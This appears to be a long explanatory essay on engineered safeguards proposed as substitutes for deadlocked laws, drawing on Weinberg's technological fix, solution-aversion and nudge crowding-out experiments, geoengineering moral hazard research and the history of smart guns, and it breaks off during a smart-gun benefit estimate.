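# Technical safety mechanisms offered as a way around political deadlock

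## What it means to use engineering in place of a contested law

A personalized gun, or smart gun, is a firearm that fires only for its authorized user. In the United States it is a political proposal as well as a product. Scholars writing on The Society Pages, a sociology website, observed that gun politics is polarized even though strong majorities of Americans, including gun owners, support background checks for all firearm purchases. They looked for compromises that might work despite this polarization, and one was to "promote technological solutions" such as the personalized gun.

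The suggestion belongs to a wider practice. When a contested law cannot pass, engineers, researchers and sometimes the law's own opponents propose a technical substitute, an engineered safeguard that would achieve part of what the law was meant to do. They do this in response to political deadlock, in which a law with substantial support cannot pass, or cannot survive in court, within the period that matters. Plenty of bills fail for ten years and then pass, and while a legislator may be able to wait that long, the law may then come too late to help the parents of a child who is now eight.

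An engineered substitute achieves only part of what the law would, and often not the part its supporters cared about most. A background check stops a buyer with a disqualifying record, but a personalized gun would not, because that buyer would become its authorized user. The gun would stop a toddler who finds it in a drawer, or a burglar who steals it, from firing it.

This kind of offer has shaped long public arguments over smart guns, content filters and controls on AI chips. Backers of smart guns have presented them as common ground between gun owners and supporters of gun control. Content filters are programs that block web pages on a particular computer or network, sometimes using labels on the pages. Opponents of American laws against indecent online speech proposed filters as a milder way to protect children. Controls on AI chips are functions that would report a chip's location or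 limit its use. Chip tracking in particular has attracted both people worried about advanced AI and people worried about smuggling.

### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear laboratory, called the general idea the technological fix. It means solving or easing a social problem with a device instead of persuading many people to behave differently. He presented it in an April 1966 lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a revised version, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, that December.

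Weinberg argues that a technical problem takes far fewer decisions to solve than a social one. On his account, a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that harm the rest, so solving it means changing many minds. By contrast, once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg also said in the April lecture, in a passage he dropped from the printed article, that an engineer who had decided to work on the bomb did not have to decide again at every experiment, while a careful driver has to be careful on every trip. Technical success is also easier to recognize, since a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the pad, whereas nobody can say exactly when a city is renewed enough.

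In this comparison, law belongs to the harder approach, which is changing people's behavior. Weinberg called this "social engineering" and described its tools as "usually legal, but also moral and educational and organizational". The technological fix was therefore an alternative to legislation, among other things, from the start. Weinberg asked how far social problems could be "circumvented" by reducing them to technological ones. He thought a fix might eliminate a problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or might only alter it enough to make it easier to resolve. The second outcome is more interesting politically because it leaves room for a law to follow.

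Weinberg thought the intrauterine device (IUD) was probably the most important new fix. A woman needs motivation only once to use an IUD, rather than every day as with the pill. According to his lecture, the Indian government was supplying five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. He acknowledged that a woman still had to accept the device, and that it solved only part of the problem where a husband's standing depended on how many children he had. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, the historian Sean Johnston (2018) points out, as Weinberg did not, that an IUD shifts some control from the user to the expert, because the attention it occasionally needs must come from a medical authority.

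Weinberg also estimated the cost of desalting seawater. Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons of water. Separating that much fresh water from the sea takes at least three kilowatt-hours of work, which would cost about half a cent with power from very large reactors. That left about 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the inefficiency of a real process. He had "little doubt" that huge desalting plants would line the world's parched coasts within ten to twenty years. He also made a moral argument, asking what right an expert has to insist that people who like green lawns and swimming pools use less water, when a technical fix would leave their preferences alone. His technical forecast fared worse than his moral argument. He went on to promote vast nuclear complexes for desalting and industry, but the Johnson administration did not pursue them.

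The hydrogen bomb was his boldest example. He suggested that it was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it relied on leaders' instinct for self-preservation and didn't require them to become more moral. He called the resulting peace "metastable", meaning that it would hold until something disturbed it hard enough. To make it more stable, he recommended two more fixes: civil defense, and desalting plants to narrow the gap between rich and poor nations.

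Near the end of the December article, Weinberg wrote that he expected social engineers to object that a fix leaves the underlying causes alone, is a "temporary" expedient at best, and tends to create new problems. They would also object that putting one into effect "requires a positive social action". He agreed with them. He wrote that technology would never replace social engineering, but it would give social engineers more options and buy time.

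The need for social action is the most awkward of these concessions for anyone hoping to escape a deadlock, because someone still has to put the device into use. Weinberg admired the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner than campaigns to improve driving. But Congress had to pass a law before safety standards bound the manufacturers, and it did so in September 1966, between Weinberg's lecture and his article.

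### Where the idea came from, and its critics

Johnston traces the phrase to the riots of August 1965 in Watts, a neighborhood of Los Angeles, which followed harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser. He wondered whether a cheap engineering fix might make riots less likely long enough for deeper social changes to work. Riots seemed to come in hot weather, so he proposed air-conditioning slum dwellings. He sent John McCone, who chaired the California investigation, an estimate of $40 million for some 150,000 homes. No written reply survives from either man. In a letter to the Harvard philosopher Emmanuel Mesthene, Weinberg conceded that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless" but said it had the advantage that "it just might work".

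The Watts letters show a hazard of the method most plainly. Weinberg had a device that could act on heat, so he treated heat as "one of the roots of the trouble" and left out policing, which no appliance could change.

Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, recounts a story that Howard Scott liked to tell. Scott led the interwar Technocracy movement, which campaigned to apply engineering principles to the whole of society. In his story, streetcar passengers kept falling from crowded running boards, and laws, policing and public education had failed to stop them. Engineers then built cars without outside platforms. This is a clear case of a design change achieving what laws had not. It went smoothly because only the streetcar companies had to make a decision, and no passenger objected on principle to losing the running board.

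Seven periodicals reprinted Weinberg's essay within about a year, but social scientists were less enthusiastic. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner who had published similar ideas in 1956, judged that earlier industrial complexes of the kind Weinberg wanted had been "dismal failures" because their builders neglected laws, customs, education and management. In the most direct critique, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and polio vaccine as sensible fixes because they complement values that people already hold, but argued that poverty was far less tractable. Their criterion is useful for predicting that a fix will do well where people agree about the end and merely find the means tiresome, and badly where they disagree about the end, as many do over guns and speech.

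Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects, and that they go wrong more often precisely because they address the underlying problem. His examples elsewhere included Marxism and the strains on the US Constitution during Watergate, which are hardly representative of legislation.

The political objection has lasted longest. In Johnston's reading, the technocrats wanted engineers to govern, while Weinberg wanted them to devise solutions to problems that others had identified. Both schemes nevertheless bypassed direct democratic involvement in favor of experts. Weinberg saw some of this danger. He worried that technical complexity was shutting the public out of debates on nuclear strategy, and he suggested creating two rival institutes to check each other's work. Such rivalry may catch mistakes, but it doesn't give the public a vote.

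"Technological fix" has since become a frequent term of abuse, as Newberry notes in the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix*, but not all later writers use it that way. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed rules in *Nature* in 2008 for deciding where fixes are worth trying. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they objected that people oversell technology as a panacea, and they wanted policy makers to know what to expect before investing.

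### Gun control as a "technological shortcut"

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the idea its most careful early defense in a 1968 essay that Newberry summarizes. Critics of brighter street lighting said that it treated a symptom and just moved crime elsewhere. Etzioni answered that nobody knew where the criminals went, and that the only established fact was that the original symptom had been reduced. He also argued from deadlock, though he did not use the word. People disagree so fervently about how to transform society, he said, that the practical choice is often between treating symptoms and doing nothing.

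Five years later, *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (Etzioni and Remp, 1973) reviewed the evidence on four such measures: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse (a drug that makes people ill if they drink) for alcoholism, the breath analyzer for highway safety and, less predictably, gun control. Etzioni and Remp counted as shortcuts only approaches that didn't require very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning or a revolution.

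Gun control is now an odd entry on that list, because it has become the standard example of a contested law that technology is supposed to let everyone avoid. The classification makes sense if the alternative is to remove the causes of violence. Restricting guns acts on the instrument and, like street lighting, leaves the motive unchanged. Weinberg, who put legal devices under social engineering, would have had to classify gun control as social. "Technical" and "social" are therefore poor labels for sorting measures, since the label a measure gets depends on what it is compared with.

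The publisher's summary cautiously states Etzioni and Remp's conclusion that technological handling of such problems "may be the answer". That caution was justified for guns. Briggs (1976), a skeptic about gun control, noted that Americans had bought 40 million newly made firearms since 1968, and took this as a sign that the problem would be hard to deal with by any means. The same stock of old guns limits what a device can achieve if manufacturers can build it only into new ones.

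Etzioni kept to his view after the school shooting in Jefferson County, Colorado. *The Truths We Must Face To Curb Youth Violence* (Etzioni, 1999) granted that gun control would not solve youth violence and that internet filters would not keep youngsters from making pipe bombs, but called it a logical trap to reject either measure for that reason. He was right about the logic, but a partial measure can still be a bad choice if people accept it instead of a better one they could have had.

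### Four relations between a device and a law

A technical substitute is defined by its relation to a law, not by its hardware alone. A device replaces a law when people offer it because the law cannot pass. It carries out a law when a statute requires it or officials use it to enforce one. It supplements a law when it adds protection that current law does not require. It can also make a law possible later, because legislators or judges can see that the device they might require exists and works.

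Several of the best examples of engineering used in place of legislation were in fact required by legislation. The child-resistant medicine cap protects toddlers without anyone having to reform their parents, but it is on the bottle in the United States because Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970. The cap's supporters won in the legislature rather than going around it. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) cites a similar case in car theft, where West Germany made steering-column locks compulsory on all new vehicles. Even the automatic railroad coupler, which Nader mentioned to Weinberg as an old example of a technological fix, became standard in America under an 1893 act of Congress.

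A lock that its owner buys voluntarily is harder to classify. A deadbolt on a house supplements the law against burglary, and nobody suggests repealing that law because deadbolts are good. If a statute already requires gun owners to lock up their weapons, a gun lock implements that requirement. If a storage bill has just failed and its opponents hand out free locks as the better answer, the same lock is a substitute for the law. The relation depends on the state of the law and the reasons people give for the device, not on the device's design.

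A device's relation to the law can also change. The breath analyzer made it practical to define drunk driving by a number, and Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 introduced both such a limit and the roadside test. Police then used the device to enforce the limit it had helped make possible. New Jersey tried to set a similar sequence in advance with a 2002 law that would make smart guns compulsory once they came on sale. A chip that reports its location is a means of enforcing an export ban where a government has one, but would be a substitute for a treaty where advocates propose it because governments cannot agree on one.

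Because of this movement, an advocate can honestly describe a proposal as a replacement for a law, while an opponent can honestly describe the same proposal as groundwork for a mandate.

### Adoption, legitimacy and backlash

A substitute's success has to be judged separately on adoption, legitimacy and backlash. Adoption is whether people make, buy, install and keep using the device. A rule is legitimate if those subject to it have reason to accept it because of who made it and how they can see, contest and change it. Backlash is opposition that the proposal itself provokes and that makes its aim harder to achieve than before, which excludes mere grumbling and hostility that already existed.

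A mechanism can be widely adopted without being legitimate. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the builders of some New York parkways set the overpasses too low for buses, which kept the urban poor away from suburban recreation areas. Historians have disputed the story, but it illustrates the problem. Every driver would use the road, though no legislature had voted for the exclusion and the people it affected might not know there was a rule to oppose. The medicine cap is more legitimate because a legislature required it in public, and the same act lets a patient ask the pharmacist for an ordinary lid.

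Adoption is the easiest of the three to measure, using sales and surveys. Legitimacy requires a judgment about reasons, and a device can lack it even when almost everyone is content. Backlash is hard to measure for a different reason, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had proposed the device. A bill that fails after a device appears might have failed anyway.

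## The argument for going around the deadlock, premise by premise

People who propose a technical substitute rarely set out their whole argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. The law is deadlocked for the period that matters.
2. The device would deliver a worthwhile share of the law's benefit.
3. The device needs the consent of fewer people than the law does, or of different people.
4. Offering the device does not lower the chance of getting a law that people will still need.

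If all four premises are true, supporters of the law have good reason to back the device too, because it does some good now without hindering the law. Most disputes are about how far each premise holds.

### How stuck the law is

Climate policy is a clear case of a law that people despair of passing. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues trace the interest in geoengineering (large, deliberate changes to the planet's environment to offset warming) partly to industrial societies' lack of political will to cut carbon dioxide emissions. They also make a separate complaint that does not depend on political deadlock, which is that emission limits would probably have a negligible effect even if widely adopted.

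*The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the resistance to regulating greenhouse gases. Many people see regulation as creating losers, most obviously fossil fuel companies and those who depend on them for energy. In international talks, each country tries to make the others carry as much of the burden as possible.

An advocate of a device has to show only that the law is likely to take years to pass, not that it will never pass. Suppose a bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing each year. The chance that it is still not law is about 59% after five years (0.9⁵) and about 35% after ten. If the harm recurs every year, a device that could be on sale in two years is worth having, even to someone confident that the law will eventually pass.

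This premise is a forecast, and political forecasts can be wrong. In early 2022 Congress had not passed a major gun law for almost thirty years. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and a month later President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which among other things tightened checks on buyers under 21. The act did not require a background check for every purchase, so a forecast that Congress would not pass that requirement would have been correct. "Gun control is blocked" is therefore too vague to support the argument, especially as several states passed gun laws while Congress passed no major ones. The premise has to specify a law, a legislature and a period. A constitutional ruling is usually harder to overcome than a hostile legislature, because the law's supporters cannot remove it by winning the next election.

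The person making the forecast may also influence the outcome. A senator who votes against a bill and then recommends a device because the bill cannot pass is partly predicting his own vote. He may sincerely think the device is better policy, but that is an argument about its merits, which would apply even if the bill could pass.

### How much of the benefit the device delivers

A rough estimate of a device's benefit needs only three numbers:

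**share of harm avoided = share of harm the device could address × share of items carrying it × share of those where it is switched on and works**

In an invented example, portable heaters injure 1,000 people a year in one country. A bill to ban them from bedrooms has stalled, and an engineer proposes a switch that turns a heater off when it tips over. Tipping causes 600 of the injuries, so the switch could prevent up to 60% of the total. Five years later, 30% of the heaters in use have the switch, and 80% of those switches work and haven't been taped down. The switch therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 14.4%, of the injuries, which is 144 a year.

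The stalled bill is not helping those 144 people a year. The number will grow as old heaters wear out, and the share would reach 48% if every heater had the switch. But an inventor who mentions only the 60% overstates the current benefit about fourfold. This mistake is easy to make because the 60% is the only one of the three numbers anyone can know before the device goes on sale.

The multiplication is also valid only if the heaters with the switch were originally as dangerous as those without it. But careful people may buy safety devices first. If the households that bought the switch had previously had half as many injuries per heater as everyone else, their 30% of the heaters would account for about 18% of the injuries. The switch would then prevent about 85 injuries a year instead of 144.

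Replacement is also slow. If owners replace one heater in twenty each year, and every new one has the switch, it takes six years for 30% of heaters to have it. Without a law that requires the switch, some manufacturers will leave it out, and reaching 30% will take longer.

The formula leaves out any new harm that the device causes. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* gives the example of filters that use nanoparticles to purify water cheaply for vulnerable populations. When people throw the filters away, the particles could escape and make the waste far more toxic. Anyone using the formula has to subtract such harms, which are often the hardest to estimate in advance.

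Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes help to predict which devices will do well. As ASU News sets them out, there are three:

1. The technology should largely embody the link between cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People should be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should concentrate on improving a standardized technical core that already exists.

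Sarewitz and Nelson use vaccination as their good example and teaching children to read as their bad one. A vaccine acts on almost all the variables that matter for preventing a disease, so it works even in an American health care system that they call "notoriously dysfunctional". The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have been improving on it for more than two centuries. Reading instruction has no equivalent technology at its core. No method has achieved lasting dominance, and they saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century.

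They also noted in 2008 that vaccines have provoked moral and practical opposition from the start. They thought this opposition failed to stop the technology's long-term advance partly because vaccines' effectiveness is so hard to dispute. Measles vaccination among American kindergarteners has fallen since the pandemic, so it now seems that a technology can satisfy all three rules and still lose some of its users.

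The tip-over switch fits these rules well. A web filter fits the rule about clear criteria less well, because parents disagree about which pages it should block and so cannot agree on whether a new version is an improvement.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta discovered the electric battery without a body of theory to support his research or a standardized core to improve. Meeting all the rules doesn't guarantee progress either, because technical change is always uncertain. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising projects and propose combining experts' opinions on each rule into a score between 0 and 1.

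Their scoring method includes a "veto axiom", under which a technology that completely fails one rule scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. This seems slightly inconsistent with their claim that the rules are not necessary, since Volta's battery might have scored zero. The axiom is still sensible for deciding which technologies should get public money. The benefit formula works the same way, giving a device no benefit if nobody switches it on, even if it could prevent every injury.

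### Whose consent it needs

Sarewitz also made the political claim that technologies that meet the three rules are better able to overcome the political and organizational obstacles that slow social progress. One reason to believe him is that a device may need fewer people to agree. A manufacturer can add a switch to a heater after a few meetings, while a contested federal law in the United States needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, the president's signature and then judges who will uphold it.

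Issues in Science and Technology describes a case for clean energy that uses the same reasoning. If clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it, so a focus on technology would "sidestep that fight" over how to share the burden. The argument depends heavily on that price drop, because making a technology cheap can take public money, which a legislature has to approve. Congress did pass large clean-energy subsidies in 2022, when a carbon tax had no realistic prospect, but in 2025 a different Congress cut many of them back.

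A technical safeguard does not always need fewer people to agree to it than a law does. A few managers can decide to build it into everything their company sells, but if it is an optional extra, each buyer has to choose it, and persuading a million buyers may be harder than getting 60 votes in the Senate.

The other version of the premise is that a device can win over people who oppose the law. The main evidence comes from research on solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when its proposed solution conflicts with one's values. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies to test whether this tendency explains why Republicans are more skeptical than Democrats about climate science.

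In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy response. Some saw a policy that emphasized a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others saw one that emphasized the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* reports that 22% of Republicans in the regulation group believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% in the free-market group. Democrats' answers did not depend on which policy they saw.

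Campbell and Kay also found the effect among liberals. Participants considered violent home break-ins together with a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This suggests that people on either side can become less willing to believe in a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy.

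The experiments' samples were small, however, ranging from 120 to 188 people according to Duke University. If 188 people had split evenly between the two parties and the two policies, each policy group would have contained 47 Republicans. The margin of error on the 33-point gap would then have been about 19 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 52 points.

Recent replications are another reason for caution. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers an earlier finding that conservatives respond better to environmental appeals that invoke conservative values. Voit and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce it in two studies. Their result weakens the broader hope that better framing will close the gap, but it does not refute Campbell and Kay, who changed the solution rather than the values in the appeal.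 In a large project reported in 2026, only about half of 164 papers replicated, and the median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. A large direct replication of the warming experiment would be very useful.

Even if Campbell and Kay's result is solid, it leaves a gap in the argument, because they measured whether people believed in a problem. Someone may come to accept that the planet is warming and still refuse to pay for green technology.

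*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) used a much larger sample of about 3,000 people, half American and half English. One group first read a news story in which scientists called for stricter emission limits, a second read one in which scientists called for investment in geoengineering, and a control group read about developers paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read an article that the researchers had assembled from real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought.

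The researchers compared "hierarchical individualists", who tend to value commerce and doubt environmental risks, with "egalitarian communitarians", who tend to distrust commerce and take those risks seriously. The two groups disagreed less about the validity of the climate article after the geoengineering story than after the story about emission limits. But Kahan and colleagues also report that the groups disagreed about as much after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights. The geoengineering story therefore avoided the extra division that the call for emission limits produced, at least among Americans, without bringing the groups closer together.

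Compared with the emission-limits group, hierarchical individualists in the geoengineering group rated the article 0.17 higher on the researchers' scale, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The drop should worry anyone hoping to win new allies with a device, because the people who became more skeptical were already inclined to support the law. The gap between the camps over the risk of climate change itself did not differ significantly between the groups.

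Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015) objects to the experiment's premise, arguing that the geoengineering story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to what advocates of geoengineering believe. In the story, scientists presented geoengineering as a necessary and more effective alternative to even stricter emission limits, although the study's abstract calls it a "supplement" to restricting emissions. The objection suggests that an honest account of geoengineering might have appealed less to hierarchical individualists, but it does not undermine the finding that people react to the kind of solution on offer.

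A device can also become associated with one political side. In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (*Solution spillover*, 2025) paired issues that did not divide liberals from conservatives with solutions that suited one ideology. The two sides then began to disagree about how much the issues mattered. Some of this was solution aversion, and the rest was what they call solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. The belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense helped to drive the process.

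Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, a podcast host's summary of an interview with Kafka and Campbell, uses childhood obesity as an example. It was hard to object to concern about the problem until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. School lunches are among the least threatening policy issues, so being mild will not protect a device from becoming partisan in the same way. An advocate can still try to find supporters in both parties before one party takes up the device.

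The drawback of needing fewer people's consent is that everyone else has less say. Brookings points out that buyers normally have some influence over a product because they can choose a competitor's. A technological fix tends to be controlled by a few developers and is disruptive by design, so Brookings wants the people it will affect to have a say well before the work is finished. This is good advice, but following it sacrifices some of the speed that made the fix attractive.

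### Whether the device costs the law support

Kafka and Campbell advise offering several solutions to a problem, since people can easily reject a problem that comes with only one. This advice looks risky for anyone who still wants the law, given the research on crowding out, in which a stronger measure loses support when a weaker or easier one is on offer.

The best experiments concern nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose otherwise. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, describes what led to the experiments. In 2017 Richard Thaler, the economist who helped popularize nudges, remarked that the only reference anyone gave for a worry of this kind was an op-ed. Loewenstein had co-written the op-ed, and he, Hagmann and Ho decided to collect some evidence.

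The researchers published six experiments in 2019. In most of them, participants considered a carbon tax of $40 per ton and a nudge that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan by default. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have to give up the tax to get the nudge. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge first. They also tested a pair of retirement policies, with automatic enrollment in a savings plan as the nudge and a higher Social Security tax to pay for an expansion of the program.

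| Participants and policies | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, carbon tax, standard description | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, description stressing the cost of living | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, carbon tax and green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, carbon tax and retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
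| 1,208 people, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| Same experiment, Social Security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 641 public policy alumni, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| Same experiment, Social Security tax | 64% | 54% |

Several of the smaller drops could individually be chance, but the pattern is consistent. People became less willing to support the carbon tax when the nudge addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge did not change support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

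The result for the alumni is the most worrying. More than half reported that they had held a job influencing public policy, yet their support for the carbon tax still fell by 17 points when they considered the nudge first. They also rated the tax as slightly less effective than the nudge, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

The final experiment tested ways of preventing this loss of support. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Among people who considered the nudge first, explaining how little it would achieve raised support for the tax to 72%, and explaining that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither explanation made people significantly less willing to support the nudge. If advocates of the heater switch tell people that it prevents 14% of injuries, not 60%, they should help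 preserve support for the bedroom ban without losing support for the switch.

These experiments were surveys about hypothetical decisions. A legislator under pressure from donors and voters may respond more strongly than the participants did, or may have settled on a position years ago. Still, given the results, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that a weaker measure doesn't undermine a stronger one.

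Experiments on geoengineering have mostly found no such effect. In that field, the worry is usually called moral hazard, meaning that people might do less to cut emissions if they think technology will protect them from the consequences. Kahan and colleagues found that people who had read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested behavior as well as opinions. Some of the study's 2,284 American participants received information about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The information had no meaningful effect on donations to climate charities, clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax, or stated intentions to cut emissions. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*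 (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title but acknowledges that some earlier research points the other way. A Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people also found little or no effect on support for an environmental charity, except when the messages used extreme messengers or framings.

Group games have produced similar results. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry and colleagues had groups of players decide how much to spend on cutting emissions and whether to use solar geoengineering. They found no evidence that having the technology reduced the effort to cut emissions. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* cites another game, from Andrews, Delton and Kline's *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022). The players who represented citizens did not reduce their effort, but the players who represented policymakers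 expected them to, and so held back a technology that would have helped everyone.

Gernot Wagner, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, nevertheless calls the crowding-out effect "clearly real". He expects vested interests to use the technology as one more excuse for doing too little about emissions, though he does not think this is a reason to stop studying it. Most of the experiments don't count against his point about vested interests, because they test how individuals react to a short text or a game. An industry with a lobbying budget can repeat a message for years and aim it at the few legislators whose votes matter.

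Nobody has established why nudges reduce support for a tax while geoengineering mostly does not. One plausible explanation is that a default energy plan sounds painless, whereas a proposal to dim the sun makes the problem sound desperate. If so, most devices that people offer in place of laws are more like nudges than geoengineering. A gun lock or a web filter is cheap and familiar, and it lets people feel that someone has dealt with the problem.

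The more a device achieves, the more crowding out an advocate can tolerate. Suppose the bedroom ban would prevent 400 heater injuries a year, while the switch prevents 144. Offering the switch is then a mistake only if it lowers the ban's chance of passing by more than 36 percentage points, since 36% of 400 is 144. A drop that size would be enormous. (The true threshold is somewhat lower, because the switch would prevent fewer additional injuries if the ban passed as well.) But if only one heater in sixteen had the switch, it would prevent 30 injuries, and a drop of 7.5 points would cancel the gain.

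The ban's chance of passing matters just as much. If it were only 5%, offering the switch could lower it by at most five percentage points, so even the 30-injury version would be worth offering. If it were 50%, the ban's supporters would have far more to lose, and the offer might create the deadlock it was meant to get around by giving wavering legislators a reason to vote no.

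## Smart guns and the law that their arrival would trigger

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would ban its dealers from selling ordinary handguns a few years after smart guns came on the market. The state never applied the ban and repealed it in 2019. The law was partly responsible for keeping smart guns off the market, and many inventors, officials and gun owners now blame it for their absence. Early smart guns also had technical and commercial weaknesses unrelated to legislation.

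### How a gun recognizes its user

A smart gun stays locked unless a signal from the person holding it matches a stored record. The oldest common design uses a radio tag in a ring or watch that the owner wears. A reader in the gun picks up the tag's code and releases the firing mechanism if the code is correct. Because the gun checks only the tag, a thief who takes both the gun and the tag can fire it, and so can an attacker who grabs the gun while the owner's hand is still within range. An owner who isn't wearing the tag and has left it out of range cannot fire the gun.

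Other designs use a sensor in the grip to compare a fingerprint with a stored template, or a camera to do the same with a face. The owner then has no separate device to lose or lend, but a sensor may not read a wet or dirty finger, and a camera needs a view of the face. Biofire, a Colorado company, put both sensors into one pistol. Its founder described the gun to a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (Kloepfer, 2025). It can store up to five users, chosen by the owner. No mechanical link connects the trigger to the firing pin, so electronics determine in under a millisecond whether the gun fires. The gun locks again as soon as it leaves an authorized user's hand. It has no wireless connection, which rules out remote attacks.

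Any such system can mistakenly reject the owner or accept a stranger. Suppose each of two sensors fails to recognize the owner 5% of the time and accepts a stranger once in 10,000 tries. If either sensor can unlock the gun and their failures are independent, both will reject the owner only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), while the chance of accepting a stranger roughly doubles, to 2 in 10,000. That is a good trade-off for most households. But the failures may not be independent, because an owner with a bloody hand may also be holding the gun at an odd angle.

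The gun can also simply malfunction. A Biofire prototype twice failed to fire during a demonstration for Reuters in April 2023, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. Kloepfer blamed pre-production mechanical parts and said the electronics had passed full testing, but a user in danger needs both to work. Biometric Update noted that the company was taking orders before releasing any failure rates. Cohen (2026), in a law journal article that favors smart guns, still found too few independent reviews to verify Biofire's claims.

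People can also defeat the lock on purpose. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed that about $15 worth of magnets could make the Armatix iP1, a German radio-controlled pistol, fire without its watch. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board decides which handguns dealers in that state may sell. In its *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), members warn that someone who tampered with Biofire's electronic trigger might even make the gun fully automatic.

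### Which deaths a smart gun could prevent

A smart gun can prevent only deaths in which an unauthorized person would have pulled the trigger. It can stop a toddler, a burglar or a teenager who takes a parent's pistol during a crisis, but not an owner who shoots himself, a husband who shoots his wife or a hunter who mistakes a friend for a deer. Firearms killed about 47,000 Americans in 2023. Most of those deaths were suicides, many by people using their own guns.

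Researchers have studied accidental shootings most closely. For *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths* (2003), Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues examined every such death in Maryland and Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998. They applied coding rules to details of the victim, shooter, weapon and circumstances to decide whether each of three devices would have prevented the death. They judged that a personalized gun would have prevented 43 of the 117 deaths (37%), an indicator showing that the gun was loaded 20%, and a safety that stops a gun from firing when its magazine is out 4%. At least one of the devices would have prevented 52 of the deaths.

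Vernick and colleagues estimated that the devices might have prevented 442 deaths nationally in 2000 if every gun in the country had had all three. Scaling that figure by 43/52 gives about 365 deaths for personalization alone. Accidents now seem to kill fewer people than that total implies. *Unintentional firearm deaths in the United States 2005–2015* gives an average of about 430 a year, and Massachusetts's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025) puts the number at 463 in 2023. Applying the same 37% to that year would give about 170, so 365 is a generous ceiling for the accidental deaths that personalization could prevent in a year.

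The stock of existing guns shrinks it drastically. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned about 393 million firearms in 2017, and they have bought many millions since. Using the benefit formula, suppose that Americans own one million smart guns and that 90% of them work as intended:

**365 deaths × (1 million ÷ 393 million) × 0.9 ≈ 0.8 deaths prevented a year**

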